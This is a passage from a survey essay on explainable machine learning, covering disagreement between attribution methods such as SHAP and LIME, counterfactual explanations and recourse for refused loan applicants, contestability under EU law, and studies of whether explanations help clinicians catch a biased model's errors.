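In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often attributions conflict in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had run into disagreements between methods. The data scientists didn't expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales. They objected when the methods produced different top features, ranked them in a different order or showed them pushing the prediction in different directions. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

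Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. These included data on 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features, and on 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, with seven. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, and stronger still on news articles, where every word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both used the same large patches of the image.

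In a study of how people settle conflicts between explanations, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of them. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they favoured SHAP in two-thirds of the cases where it was one of the options. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind a method or how recent its paper was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were to the model.

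These are small samples, but choosing explanations by intuition is worrying even if only some people do it, because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. An applicant who suspects discrimination most needs to see the surprising explanation, but someone choosing by intuition would discard it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) disputes what the disagreements mean, because many methods calculate different quantities and shouldn't be expected to agree. A conflict is informative only if both methods explain the same output, use the same reference and fill in missing features the same way, so the paper proposes checking these points before drawing any conclusion. The table above supports this, since each row is a correct answer to a slightly different question. The check is useful to a data scientist but much less useful to a borrower, who can't tell from her letter which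 quantity the lender's tool calculated.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might make developers' work easier, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What an attribution leaves open

Even with one method and one reference, the applicant may not learn what she wants to know. Suppose a model uses only income. She earns 30 and scores 0.8, while the reference person earns 50 and scores 1.2. Attributions must add up to the difference between the two scores, so income gets −0.4. This figure depends only on the scores at 30 and 50, so it doesn't show whether earning a little more would help her, although most readers would think it does. If the model's score dips to 0.6 at an income of 35 before rising again, the attribution is still −0.4, but a small pay rise to 35 would lower her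 score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. "Complete" means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference data. "Linear" means that if the features don't interact, each gets the attribution it would have had on its own. For any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising or falling with income, there are models that respond in each way but for which the method gives the feature the same attribution.

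Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell which kind of model she is dealing with. If her rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when more income helps, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 20% of the time when more income hurts. She could get the same guarantees by ignoring the attribution and guessing "helps" 80% of the time and "hurts" the rest.

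The theorem has two conditions. The feature must vary over a continuous range around the applicant, with some of the reference data outside the range she is asking about. The model must also be of a type, such as a neural network, that can take many different shapes away from her case. Linear models cannot, so the theorem does not apply to the three-feature loan formula. Even for neural networks, the theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for ordinary trained models.

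Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approvals. They trained ten neural networks on each and picked 20 cases. They moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and compared the real change in output with what the attributions suggested. In almost all the experiments, SHAP did about as well as random guessing, both at telling whether moving a feature up or down would help and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

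They suggest running the model many times with slightly different inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, that a reasonably smooth model is sensitive to any of ten features. A lender can do this easily, so it has little excuse for relying on a SHAP value to tell applicants that more income would help. Applicants can't do it unless the lender gives them access to the model.

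Later work has extended the criticism. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that even faithfulness is too weak a standard, because an explanation that only restates the decision is perfectly faithful. An informative explanation has to rule out some of the ways the model might behave. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. In the two-feature example, the lender would say that high debt and a new job together took 0.9 off the score. That is true and avoids an arbitrary split, but with hundreds of features somebody has to choose the groups.

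### Retraining the model

Attributions can also change when a lender retrains its model on the same data. Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs can produce models that are equally accurate but rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be true to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order.

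A model can get much the same information from income as from the ratio of debt to income, for example, and chance partly determines which one it uses more. Over 20 retrainings, each might rank first about half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable feature rankings.

Caraker and colleagues' rankings describe each feature's average importance across everybody, not the reasons for one refusal. They therefore don't quite support the paper's conclusion that a lender's refusal letter could change with the random seed, the number that starts the training process. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify heart traces, comes closer to individual cases. Networks that differed only in their random seed all performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged just 0.52. It was slightly higher, at 0.57, for the easy task of recognising a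 normal rhythm.

To make rankings more stable, Caraker and colleagues average the attributions of at least 25 models. Fewer than 1% of rankings then flip, and the method reports interchangeable features as tied. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know what matters in the data, but less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models was used to refuse her. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and an average that includes other models does not provide one unless the lender uses all of them together to make the decision.

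Changes in how the data are recorded can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when a developer replaces exact values, such as ages, with bands. SHAP's attributions shifted by more than its random error, even though the predictions hardly changed. LIME's mostly shifted by no more than they did when the researchers ran it twice without changing anything. LIME also reports a score for how well its formula fits the model, but the typical score stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 even when the attribution for age had clearly moved, so users relying on it would not have noticed the change. The paper suggests publishing the size of the random error next to each attribution, so that readers can tell a real difference from noise.

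### Explanations from an interested party

These choices matter more when the person making them has a stake in the result. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast a developer looking for bugs, who wants the truth, with a bank that has refused a loan and would prefer an explanation nobody can challenge. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.

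Their experiments suggest that this gives the bank a lot of discretion. In an invented dataset with two groups of people, switching the reference from one group to everybody moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other. On real diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, so a reader could not have told from them whether the model had learned anything.

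A bank can exploit this leeway without lying, and companies can also deliberately make explanations look harmless. The experiments show that this is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Legislators could reduce the leeway by prescribing one method and one reference group, as tax law prescribes how to depreciate a machine. That would stop lenders from choosing whichever explanation suits them, but it would not make the prescribed explanation informative.

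Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations, because checking them requires running the model, and if she can run it she can test it for discrimination herself. This is persuasive for an examiner assessing the model as a whole, but it offers less to someone like CK, who wanted to know why a company had refused her in particular.

Applicants could pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) finds that the number of decisions and explanations needed for such a check can be impractically large when a model has many features. With a complex model, people who receive only a decision and an explanation may therefore have no way to verify that the company didn't make the explanation up. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted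 for CK would have allowed roughly this kind of check, but six months of scores might have been far too few.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A company that must comply with the EU's AI Act still has to choose an explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten by how well they meet three sets of duties: the technical documentation developers must prepare, the instructions they must give deployers, and the explanations Article 86 entitles affected people to receive.

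The Act doesn't list technical properties, so Sovrano and colleagues derived them from its text and aims. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name every feature that influenced the output and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is partly required. The documentation duties also call for completeness and detail, but not brevity.

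They rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property, averaged the ratings within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and then averaged the categories. A partial requirement counts half as much as a mandatory one. For Article 86, SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, where briefer explanations score higher. These average to 0.80. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, comes second with 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses Shapley values to build rules, gets 0.67. By the same formula, LIME gets 0.40. SHAP also comes first for the other two sets of duties.

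Anchors' second place shows a weakness in the formula. Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory, but the formula lets Anchors offset the lowest possible stability rating with full marks for brevity. A court that considered stability mandatory would be unlikely to accept brevity instead.

The ratings are also open to question. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reviewing the literature, but they did not test the methods on models. The ratings only compare these ten methods with one another, so even a method rated 5 may not be good enough for a court. SHAP's top rating for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with the finding that some versions give credit to features the model does not use, and its high rating for stability rests on the assumption that the model is fixed. The ranking held when Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal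 weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way.

They state that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking could help a company shortlist methods, and a developer will find the reasons for each rating more useful than the total scores. The ranking leaves out models that people can read directly, so a company can't use it to decide whether it needs one of these methods at all.

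### Finding faults in a model

Attributions have a much better record as a tool for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the ordinary accuracy test but was right 69% of the time on a new set of web pages, compared with 57% for the original.

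They then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to look at LIME's explanations and delete words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained models did much better on the new pages.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately built a bad model that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all taken a course in machine learning and the fault was easy to see, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether explanations help a doctor judge a single prediction.

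These successes are compatible with the impossibility results. A developer can treat an attribution as a hypothesis to test. If it points to snow, she can collect photographs of huskies in snow and see whether the model gets them wrong, so she loses only an afternoon if the attribution is misleading. Bordt and colleagues, despite their criticism, also accept that attributions are useful for debugging. FinRegLab's finding that some tools reliably identify the features behind credit refusals does not contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, because a tool can identify the right feature without showing what a small change in it would do. An applicant usually gets only one letter and, unlike a developer, has no way to test the explanation in it.

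### Readable models

The accuracy figures that Krishna and colleagues report also support Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy on data in tables, though their experiments were not meant to settle the question. On the German loan data, logistic regression, a simple weighted formula much like a scorecard, was right for 74% of applicants. A random forest was right for 75%, a neural network for 70%, and boosted trees, another method that combines many decision trees, for 69%. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression and the neural network both had 84% accuracy.

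The German test covered only 200 applicants, so the difference between 74% and 75% is two people. Krishna and colleagues also didn't try to build the best possible version of each model. A large bank with millions of records might gain more from a complex model, and even a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money across millions of loans. But a lender that wants to use a model it can't explain could at least be asked to show how much accuracy it would lose by using one it can explain.

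Readable models avoid only some of the difficulties. With a linear formula, a lender can state exactly what a change in income would do, and an examiner can check this with a calculator. But the lender must still choose whom to compare the applicant with when it picks the main reasons for a refusal. Correlated features also remain a problem. Caraker and colleagues find that the imbalance between them is most extreme for Lasso, a common way of fitting short linear formulas, which tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other. An applicant could then get an accurate explanation that names her income, even though an equally good formula would have used her debt ratio. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this with a company that had something to hide.

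## Telling applicants what would have changed the decision

A refused applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how much her debt contributed to her score. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations that tell people what would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

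Wachter and colleagues claimed that counterfactual explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one next time. They wanted people to get these explanations after good decisions as well as bad ones, whether or not a human had taken part. A company can produce the explanations without revealing how its model works, because they mention only facts about the person and the result.

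### Finding the nearest approval

The method looks for an altered version of the applicant's data that the model would approve and that is as close as possible to her real data. In symbols, it finds the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real data, x′ the altered version, f(x′) the model's output for that version, and y′ the output she wants. The function d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalizes any gap between f(x′) and y′, and the method keeps raising that term's weight, λ, until the gap is small enough.

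The loan applicant scores 0.8 and needs 1.0. Changing her income to 35, her debt to 6, or her time in her job to 3 years would be enough on its own. Many combinations would also work, such as an income of 32.5 with a debt of 7. To say which change is smallest, the lender has to decide how a thousand of debt compares with a year of work. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value.

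Suppose this figure is 10 for income, 5 for debt and 1 for years in the job. The three changes then have distances of 5/10 = 0.5, 2/5 = 0.4 and 1/1 = 1. The debt change is the smallest, so the lender tells her to reduce her debt. If its past applicants had more varied careers and the figure for years in the job were 4, the third distance would be 0.25, and the lender would tell her to wait a year.

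A poor choice of distance can produce impossible answers. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With unadjusted distances, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the adjusted distance, the same student would have needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

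For both black students in these examples, the explanation also changed their race to white, which was good evidence that the predictions depended on race. But an explanation that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to get a different result. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals.

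### Whether the applicant can make the change

The smallest change that would have led to approval may be one the applicant can't make, such as being ten years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wrote a program that searches only for changes a person could make. The lender specifies which features are fixed and which can change in only one direction, such as education, which can only increase. For a linear model, the program either finds the easiest change that would lead to approval or proves that none exists. It can also list several alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues suggest adding to American refusal letters.

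They used the program to test models trained on data about 30,000 credit card customers. The models differed mainly in how strongly training pushed them to use few features. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but only some gave every refused customer a way to be approved. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan, because customers can't change a past default. A lender could replace it with a record of recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting against them. This is a strong argument for running such tests before deployment, when the lender can still easily pick a different model.

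Ustun and colleagues scored difficulty by how far a person would have to move within the population. A score of 0.20 means that she must move at least one feature by 20 percentiles, for example from the 50th to the 70th. The median score rose from 0.20 to 0.39 as the models used fewer features. In a second dataset, they trained one model without anyone under 35, to imitate lenders that have few records of young borrowers. The young adults it refused had a median score of 0.66, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages.

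But percentiles are a crude measure of effort, and some possible changes aren't sensible. In that second experiment, the suggestions for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The program correctly treated late payments as something people can change, and adding this one happened to improve the model's prediction.

### Changes that affect other features

A counterfactual explanation assumes that one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that accurately modelling how features affect one another is very hard, and unnecessary if a person only wants to check her data for mistakes, since mistakes in different records can reasonably be treated as independent.

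This assumption matters more when the applicant acts on the explanation, for example if she moves to a better-paid job and loses her years of service. It can also make her wait too long. If she stays in her job and her ordinary repayments reduce her debt by 1,000 a year, she reaches 1.0 after eight months, not the full year that the counterfactual implies.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes explaining what would have changed a decision from recommending what to do next. A homeowner refused a renovation loan might learn that he needed a credit score 50 points higher. That explains the refusal, but he can't set his score directly, so he still needs to know which actions would raise it. Huang and Grote describe work by Karimi and colleagues that searches for the action requiring the least effort and accounts for how it would change the applicant's other features.

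To tell applicants what would have changed the decision, a lender has to know what causes what, and it usually doesn't. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) points to one source of evidence a lender may have, the same person's results before and after she acts. Some of her other circumstances will have changed in the meantime, so the comparison needs care. The lender would also learn little from it about people who tried to follow the advice and gave up.

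### Whether the advice still holds later

Suppose the applicant waits a year as advised, but the lender retrains its model in the meantime and the weight on years in the job drops from 0.2 to 0.15. With 3 years in her job, she now scores 0.85, and the lender refuses her again. The lender could have avoided this by telling her to wait until she had 4 years, which would be enough under either weight, but then she would have waited twice as long. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that protecting advice against changes in the model can make it substantially harder to follow.

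People who follow the advice can cause the model to change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could get the degree, or use a tool that posts trivial changes to GitHub every day. If many people use the tool, activity on the site stops indicating skill, and the next version of the model no longer uses it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) calls this kind of advice "moving goalposts".

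König and colleagues tested this with a simulation based on college grades. They compared advice aimed only at changing the model's prediction with advice aimed at improving the student's real performance. After the model was retrained on data that included people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for the first kind and did not change for the second. They had deliberately made the superficial changes easier, so the size of the fall is little guide to how often this happens in practice. But superficial changes will often be easier in practice too, and a method that searches for the smallest change needed for approval will tend to recommend them.

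Applicants can make a real improvement and still be rejected. In another of the paper's examples, 55% of people who already have a degree are qualified for the job. The company rejects a group of less independent people without degrees, who then get them. Only about 18% of this group become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of people with degrees who are qualified falls below one half, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

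Competition is a further problem because, when a lender has a fixed amount of money to lend or a university has a fixed number of places, each applicant who improves raises the standard for the others. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this on four real datasets and two artificial ones. Overall, people who worked to reach the original pass mark had hardly better chances than if they had done nothing. Setting higher targets helped, but meeting them took more effort. The benefits could also be uneven. In one dataset, among rejected applicants who could have reached the pass mark, the best-performing approach gave advice to 84% of men and 67% of women.

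Wachter and colleagues suggest that the company either keep an unchanged copy of the model for each person's next application or promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set time. Either remedy would make the company, which controls the model, bear the risk that the model changes, instead of the applicant. The promise would help borrowers most when the lender can lend to everyone who qualifies, but an employer with one vacancy could not make the same promise to twenty rejected applicants.

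### An error near the applicant

All of this research takes the original refusal as given. Wachter and colleagues also claimed that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. For example, an applicant who learns that she was refused because of her low income could show that the lender had the wrong figure. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) concludes that people can rarely prove enough with such an explanation to overturn a decision.

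Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who will, so it might approve everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because her chance of repaying, given her true data, was at least 90% but the model put it below that. They add two weaker claims, which concern errors about people similar to her.

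| Level of contestability | What the applicant shows | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid | Evidence the model overlooked |
| Epistemic | Her true data justify approval at the lender's accepted level of risk | Wrong data, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar data | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
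| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar data | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse the refusal, and a counterfactual doesn't reach them. Suppose each person has a true chance of repaying between 0 and 1, and the lender means to approve everyone at 0.5 or above, but its faulty model approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 learns that the model would have approved her at 0.26. She rightly objects that she and someone at 0.26 should get the same answer, but both should be refused because they are below 0.5.

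In a case from the German credit data, a decision tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Few people would defend a rule that makes larger loans easier to get, but the explanation doesn't show whether the mistake was refusing the smaller loan or approving the larger one. The tree was a poor model that classified only 68% of test applicants correctly, so such obvious mistakes may be less common with better models.

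LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person, gave the loan amount a positive weight for this applicant. If asking for more money never makes someone more likely to repay, and LIME's formula fits closely enough, some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong. The decisions could still all be right, because with a pass mark of 90%, an applicant is approved whether the estimate is 92% or 95%.

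Anchors produces if-then rules whose conditions are sufficient for the model to reach a particular decision. One such rule covered 83 past applicants, all of whom the model would refuse. Ten of them also met conditions that Freiesleben and colleagues supposed were sufficient for approval. If those conditions are sufficient, the model is wrong to refuse anyone who meets both sets of conditions, but an applicant who doesn't meet both can't use those people's cases to reverse her own refusal. An applicant who does meet both has a good argument against her refusal, though she could make it without the Anchors rule, by pointing out that she met the conditions for approval and was still refused.

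These arguments also assume that people's intuitions are correct, but they often aren't. A lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income sometimes goes with irregular earnings.

The conclusion does less damage to the case for counterfactuals if the applicant only wants a review. Huang and Grote ask for evidence of a serious possibility of error, and offering a larger loan to someone who was refused a smaller one seems to meet that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues would reply that most models make mistakes on cases similar to those of many people, so one such mistake is weak evidence. This is a fair reply to an applicant who expects to win on a counterfactual alone, but a loan officer who saw the two loan amounts should still want to look at the file.

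### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give different decisions about the same person. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and each set of choices produces a slightly different model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender with no reason to prefer the model it used has no reason to prefer that model's decision.

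They prove a lower bound on the chance of error:

P(the model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models and 30 approve the applicant. If she should have got the loan, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't have, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This bound assumes the lender's data about her is correct, and estimates of it from a limited number of models tend to be slightly too low.

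The 30% describes the lender's way of picking a model, and is easily mistaken for the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. If 70 of the models had approved her and the lender happened to use one of the other 30, the bound would still be 30%, but she would have a much better case. She should therefore be told both the bound and how many models approved her. Agreement among the models can also mislead, because if all 100 refuse her, the bound is zero even though they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

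It is also unclear whether disagreement among models should reverse a refusal. Models can be expected to disagree about applicants close to the pass mark, and a lender that approved everyone accepted by 30 out of 100 models would in effect lower its standard. Sending such cases to a loan officer seems more reasonable. But if a large majority of the models would have approved an applicant, she has a strong claim to the loan itself.

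The lender would have to sample the models at random and without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise, it could choose models that agreed with its decision. Training 100 versions of a small scorecard takes little computing power, but each version of a larger model takes more. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that every version would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability as the original.

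### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

The simplest way to reverse a decision is to correct the data. Suppose the lender's records show a debt of 8, but the applicant's true debt is 5. Her score should have been (0.04 × 30) − (0.10 × 5) + (0.2 × 2) = 1.1, so the lender no longer has a reason to refuse her. It can hardly object without questioning its own formula. But correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If her true debt were 7, she would score 0.9 and still be refused.

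To learn whether an error matters, she needs to see the records and know what the model would have done with correct ones. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if access", which would let her enter a limited number of alternative values and see the result. She could enter a debt of 5 and get 1.1 back, but she would still have to prove that 5 is the true figure.

A counterfactual can expose a data error by luck. If the lender tells Aisha that a debt of 6 would have been enough, she will notice that she already owes less than that, but hearing that an income of 35 would have been enough gives her no reason to suspect an error. For a mortgage application like hers, showing her the records is a better way to find errors. But Wachter and colleagues point out that when a company holds a lot of information, a person might have to check tens of thousands of items, and a counterfactual at least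 gives them a place to start.

The remaining kind of evidence is true, relevant information that the model did not use. A student flagged by a cheating-detection program could produce earlier drafts or handwritten notes. The loan applicant could show that she has 20,000 in savings, which the formula does not include. The program and the formula may have been correct given their inputs, but a decision-maker should use all the evidence available. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender's predictions are the best that the evidence allows.

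Real lenders don't meet that condition. A formula with three features doesn't include savings, so a person has to judge how much they matter, and may judge badly. The applicant also has to know which facts are worth sending and argue that they change her chances of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, which will favour people who negotiate well. Still, it may be the only route for someone whose situation is unusual. Yaojun's blood disorder is evidence of this kind.

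### Letting people question the model

Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside because others have studied it at length. Huang and Grote include it and find that a counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. Someone who learns that an employer's model would have given him an interview if he were white can demand a review without proving anything about his qualifications. But the same person might also have got the interview with one more year of experience, and an employer that is allowed to choose which fact to disclose will prefer to mention experience.

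An honest employer would have trouble finding the right counterfactual too. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test every combination of characteristics. Three yes-or-no characteristics give 7 combinations to test, and six give 63.

How useful a counterfactual is also depends on what other evidence the person has. Kyle Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his bipolar disorder did not affect his work, so it would have been useful for him to learn that a better personality test result would have got him an interview. An applicant with the same result but no such reports could do much less with that explanation.

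Huang and Grote conclude that people should choose the questions themselves. They propose letting each person query the model a limited number of times, with help from a caseworker, because people often don't know which of their circumstances matter. They compare this to a patient with a headache, who knows his own habits but needs a doctor to ask the right questions. Wachter and colleagues suggested something similar in 2017. They described "auditing APIs", services through which people or outside auditors could request counterfactuals.

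Answering queries may let people copy the lender's model. With the three-feature formula, four well-chosen queries that return a score are enough to work out every weight and any constant. Queries that return only "approved" or "refused" reveal less, and complex models take far more queries to copy. Limiting how many queries each person can make doesn't stop people from pooling their answers. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort to reconstruct SCHUFA's scoring formula. A lender might call that theft of its model, but pooled answers could also help applicants check whether the lender's explanations are true.

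Other people's privacy is a better reason for a limit. Someone who can query a model freely could infer sensitive information about the people in its training data. Researchers have developed ways to prevent this, but Huang and Grote say these methods work only if the number of queries is small. They don't propose a specific limit, and think it should depend on what is at stake.

The risk that applicants will game the model is a stronger objection to advising them on their next application than to letting them challenge the last decision. An applicant who learns that the model rewards GitHub activity can fake that activity. But someone who challenges a decision by saying that her debt is 5 has to prove it, and if she can, correcting the figure makes the decision more accurate.

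To prevent gaming, König and colleagues advise companies to recommend only changes that would improve a person's real qualifications. That is sensible for advice on how to get a better decision. But a company that applied the rule to everything it disclosed would never tell applicants that a meaningless feature had decided their case, which could make the decision harder to contest.

### What European law may already provide

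Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may give people rights to much of this evidence. Their argument is strongest for data and overlooked facts. People can already ask to see their personal data and have mistakes corrected. Article 22 also lets them express their point of view about an automated decision, a right that would mean little if the company could ignore new facts.

The case for what-if access is weaker. The Court of Justice has suggested that a company might explain a decision by saying how much a change in the person's data would have altered it. That supports counterfactual explanations, but it lets the company choose the changes. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people can't use their right to contest decisions without better evidence. Their argument fits the Court's view that explanations should help people contest decisions, but a court could share that view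 and still accept a well-chosen explanation from the company.

A right to know about predictive multiplicity is even harder to find in the text. Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on the non-binding recital 71, under which companies should use appropriate measures to minimise the risk of errors. The Court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and 99 models that the lender never used were not part of that procedure. The better argument is that if a lender knows its models disagree about an applicant and doesn't tell her, it has left out something important about how reliable its decision was.

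Winning a challenge may also leave a person with fewer rights. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a human makes the new decision, it is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't cover it. If the new decision also goes against her, she can't use that article to contest it.

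## Whether explanations help people judge AI advice

Some laws now entitle applicants to a human review of a refusal, but the review can correct a mistake only if the reviewer notices that the model was wrong. Doctors and chatbot users also need to catch bad advice. To test whether explanations help, researchers can give people a mix of right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and count how many decisions they get right.

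### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues published such a test of hospital clinicians in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged three possible diagnoses: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

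The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and some from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations showed which areas of the X-ray the model had focused on.

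Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by much more than the ordinary model raised it. Out of 100 diagnoses, clinicians would get 73 right on their own, about 62 with the biased model, and about 64 if they also saw its explanations. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patient didn't have, and the explanations did little to prevent this.

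The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model using irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the model, but they could still be fooled. An explanation can therefore reveal a model's fault without protecting the people who read it.

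The graduate students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies did better, but they were judging the model rather than a patient. A clinician judging a patient may take a highlighted patch of an X-ray as a hint about where the disease is.

Jabbour's study was an online survey and its participants were younger than average. A doctor on a ward could order another test or ask a colleague, so the harm in practice might be smaller. But a smaller study of specialists, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also found little benefit from explanations. The 35 neurosurgeons in it read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant.

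Participants in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* saw only correct advice, so an explanation that made them agree with everything the AI suggested would also have raised their accuracy.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Most of the early evidence in favour of explanations had a similar weakness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and people are right 60% of the time. Anything that makes people copy the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

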